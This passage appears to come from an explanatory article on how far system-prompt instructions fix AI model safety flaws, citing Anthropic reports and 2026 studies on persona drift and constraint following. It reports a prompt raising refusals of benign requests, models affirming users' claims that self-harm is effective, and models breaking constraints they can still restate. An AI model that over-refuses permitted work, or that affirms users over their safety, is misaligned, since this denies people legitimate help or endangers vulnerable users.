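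In the API column, which gives scores without a prompt, Fable 5 scored 58% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%, so the problem remained in the weights with little measurable improvement overall. This is a masked flaw, as defined earlier. Some behaviors did improve in the model itself. For example, Fable 5.1 was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm even without a prompt, but Anthropic kept the instruction against suggesting them.

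Anthropic reported in June that changing the prompt did less to stop Claude from describing self-harm as effective than it did to fix the other behaviors. For Fable 5.1, it added a line against making such statements even when the user makes them first, which again helped only partially. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that safety training conflicts with a trained tendency to affirm users. If so, an instruction would have to counteract that tendency in every conversation.

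The claude.ai prompt also had some harmful side effects. On single messages about sensitive topics, it raised Fable 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.94% to 98.51%, but it also raised refusals of benign requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. The first increase is about three times the second, so if benign requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about three to one, the prompt adds more refusals of benign requests than it prevents harmful answers, though a harmful answer may matter far more than a refusal. In longer conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 did worse on claude.ai (85%) than on the API (92%).

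Anthropic states that updates to its apps' system prompts don't apply to the API, and it encourages developers to add similar safeguards. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs Claude to recommend a working eating disorder helpline instead of a discontinued one, but Anthropic notes that Fable 5 may still mention the old one on the API. Each developer would have to find this error and write the same correction.

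### How long an instruction keeps working

Even where an instruction reaches the model, its effect can fade during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms on 18 items. The researchers compared no intervention with three kinds of added instruction, each applied only to the student's next reply.

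Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method reduced drift by 87%, using a separate model to identify which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and write a short correction. None of the methods eliminated drift. Waiting until ratings had changed was no better than intervening on a fixed schedule, so monitoring seemed more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to intervene.

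The 87% may overstate the benefit of diagnosis. The model that wrote the corrections received ratings on the same 18 items that the researchers used to judge success, so it could tailor them to the test. The experiment also had no sham correction, such as one aimed at a randomly chosen symptom. Playing a student differs from avoiding flattery or unsafe advice, so these percentages may not apply to product fixes.

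*DIAL* (2026) uses ten-turn conversations to compare prompting with a trained method that steers the model at every token. When the researchers gave the instruction only once, both methods weakened, but the trained method preserved the requested behavior better. When they restated the instruction in every turn, combining the prompt with the trained method worked best. A product could restate a short instruction every turn, but each repetition adds input tokens.

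A model may stop following an instruction even though it still remembers it. In *DriftBench*, the benchmark in *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models develop a proposal over six turns, in some cases while the user pushes for more novelty, and then restate the original constraints. The main measure counts cases where a model restates the constraints with at least 80% accuracy but has broken or stretched one of them. A reminder may not help much in such cases, because the model can already restate the constraint.

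An instruction can also become harmful when the model changes. Fable 5's prompt specified how many searches to run for simple, medium and difficult questions, while Fable 5.1's asks for as many as the answer needs. Breunig suspects that the newer models followed the numbers too literally. In another case, a user's existing instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable, and the results were much better after many of those instructions were deleted. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, quoted by Willison (2026), advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that works instead of carrying over every old instruction. This is advice rather than a measurement, but a developer can test it by running the new model on the same cases with each old instruction removed in turn.
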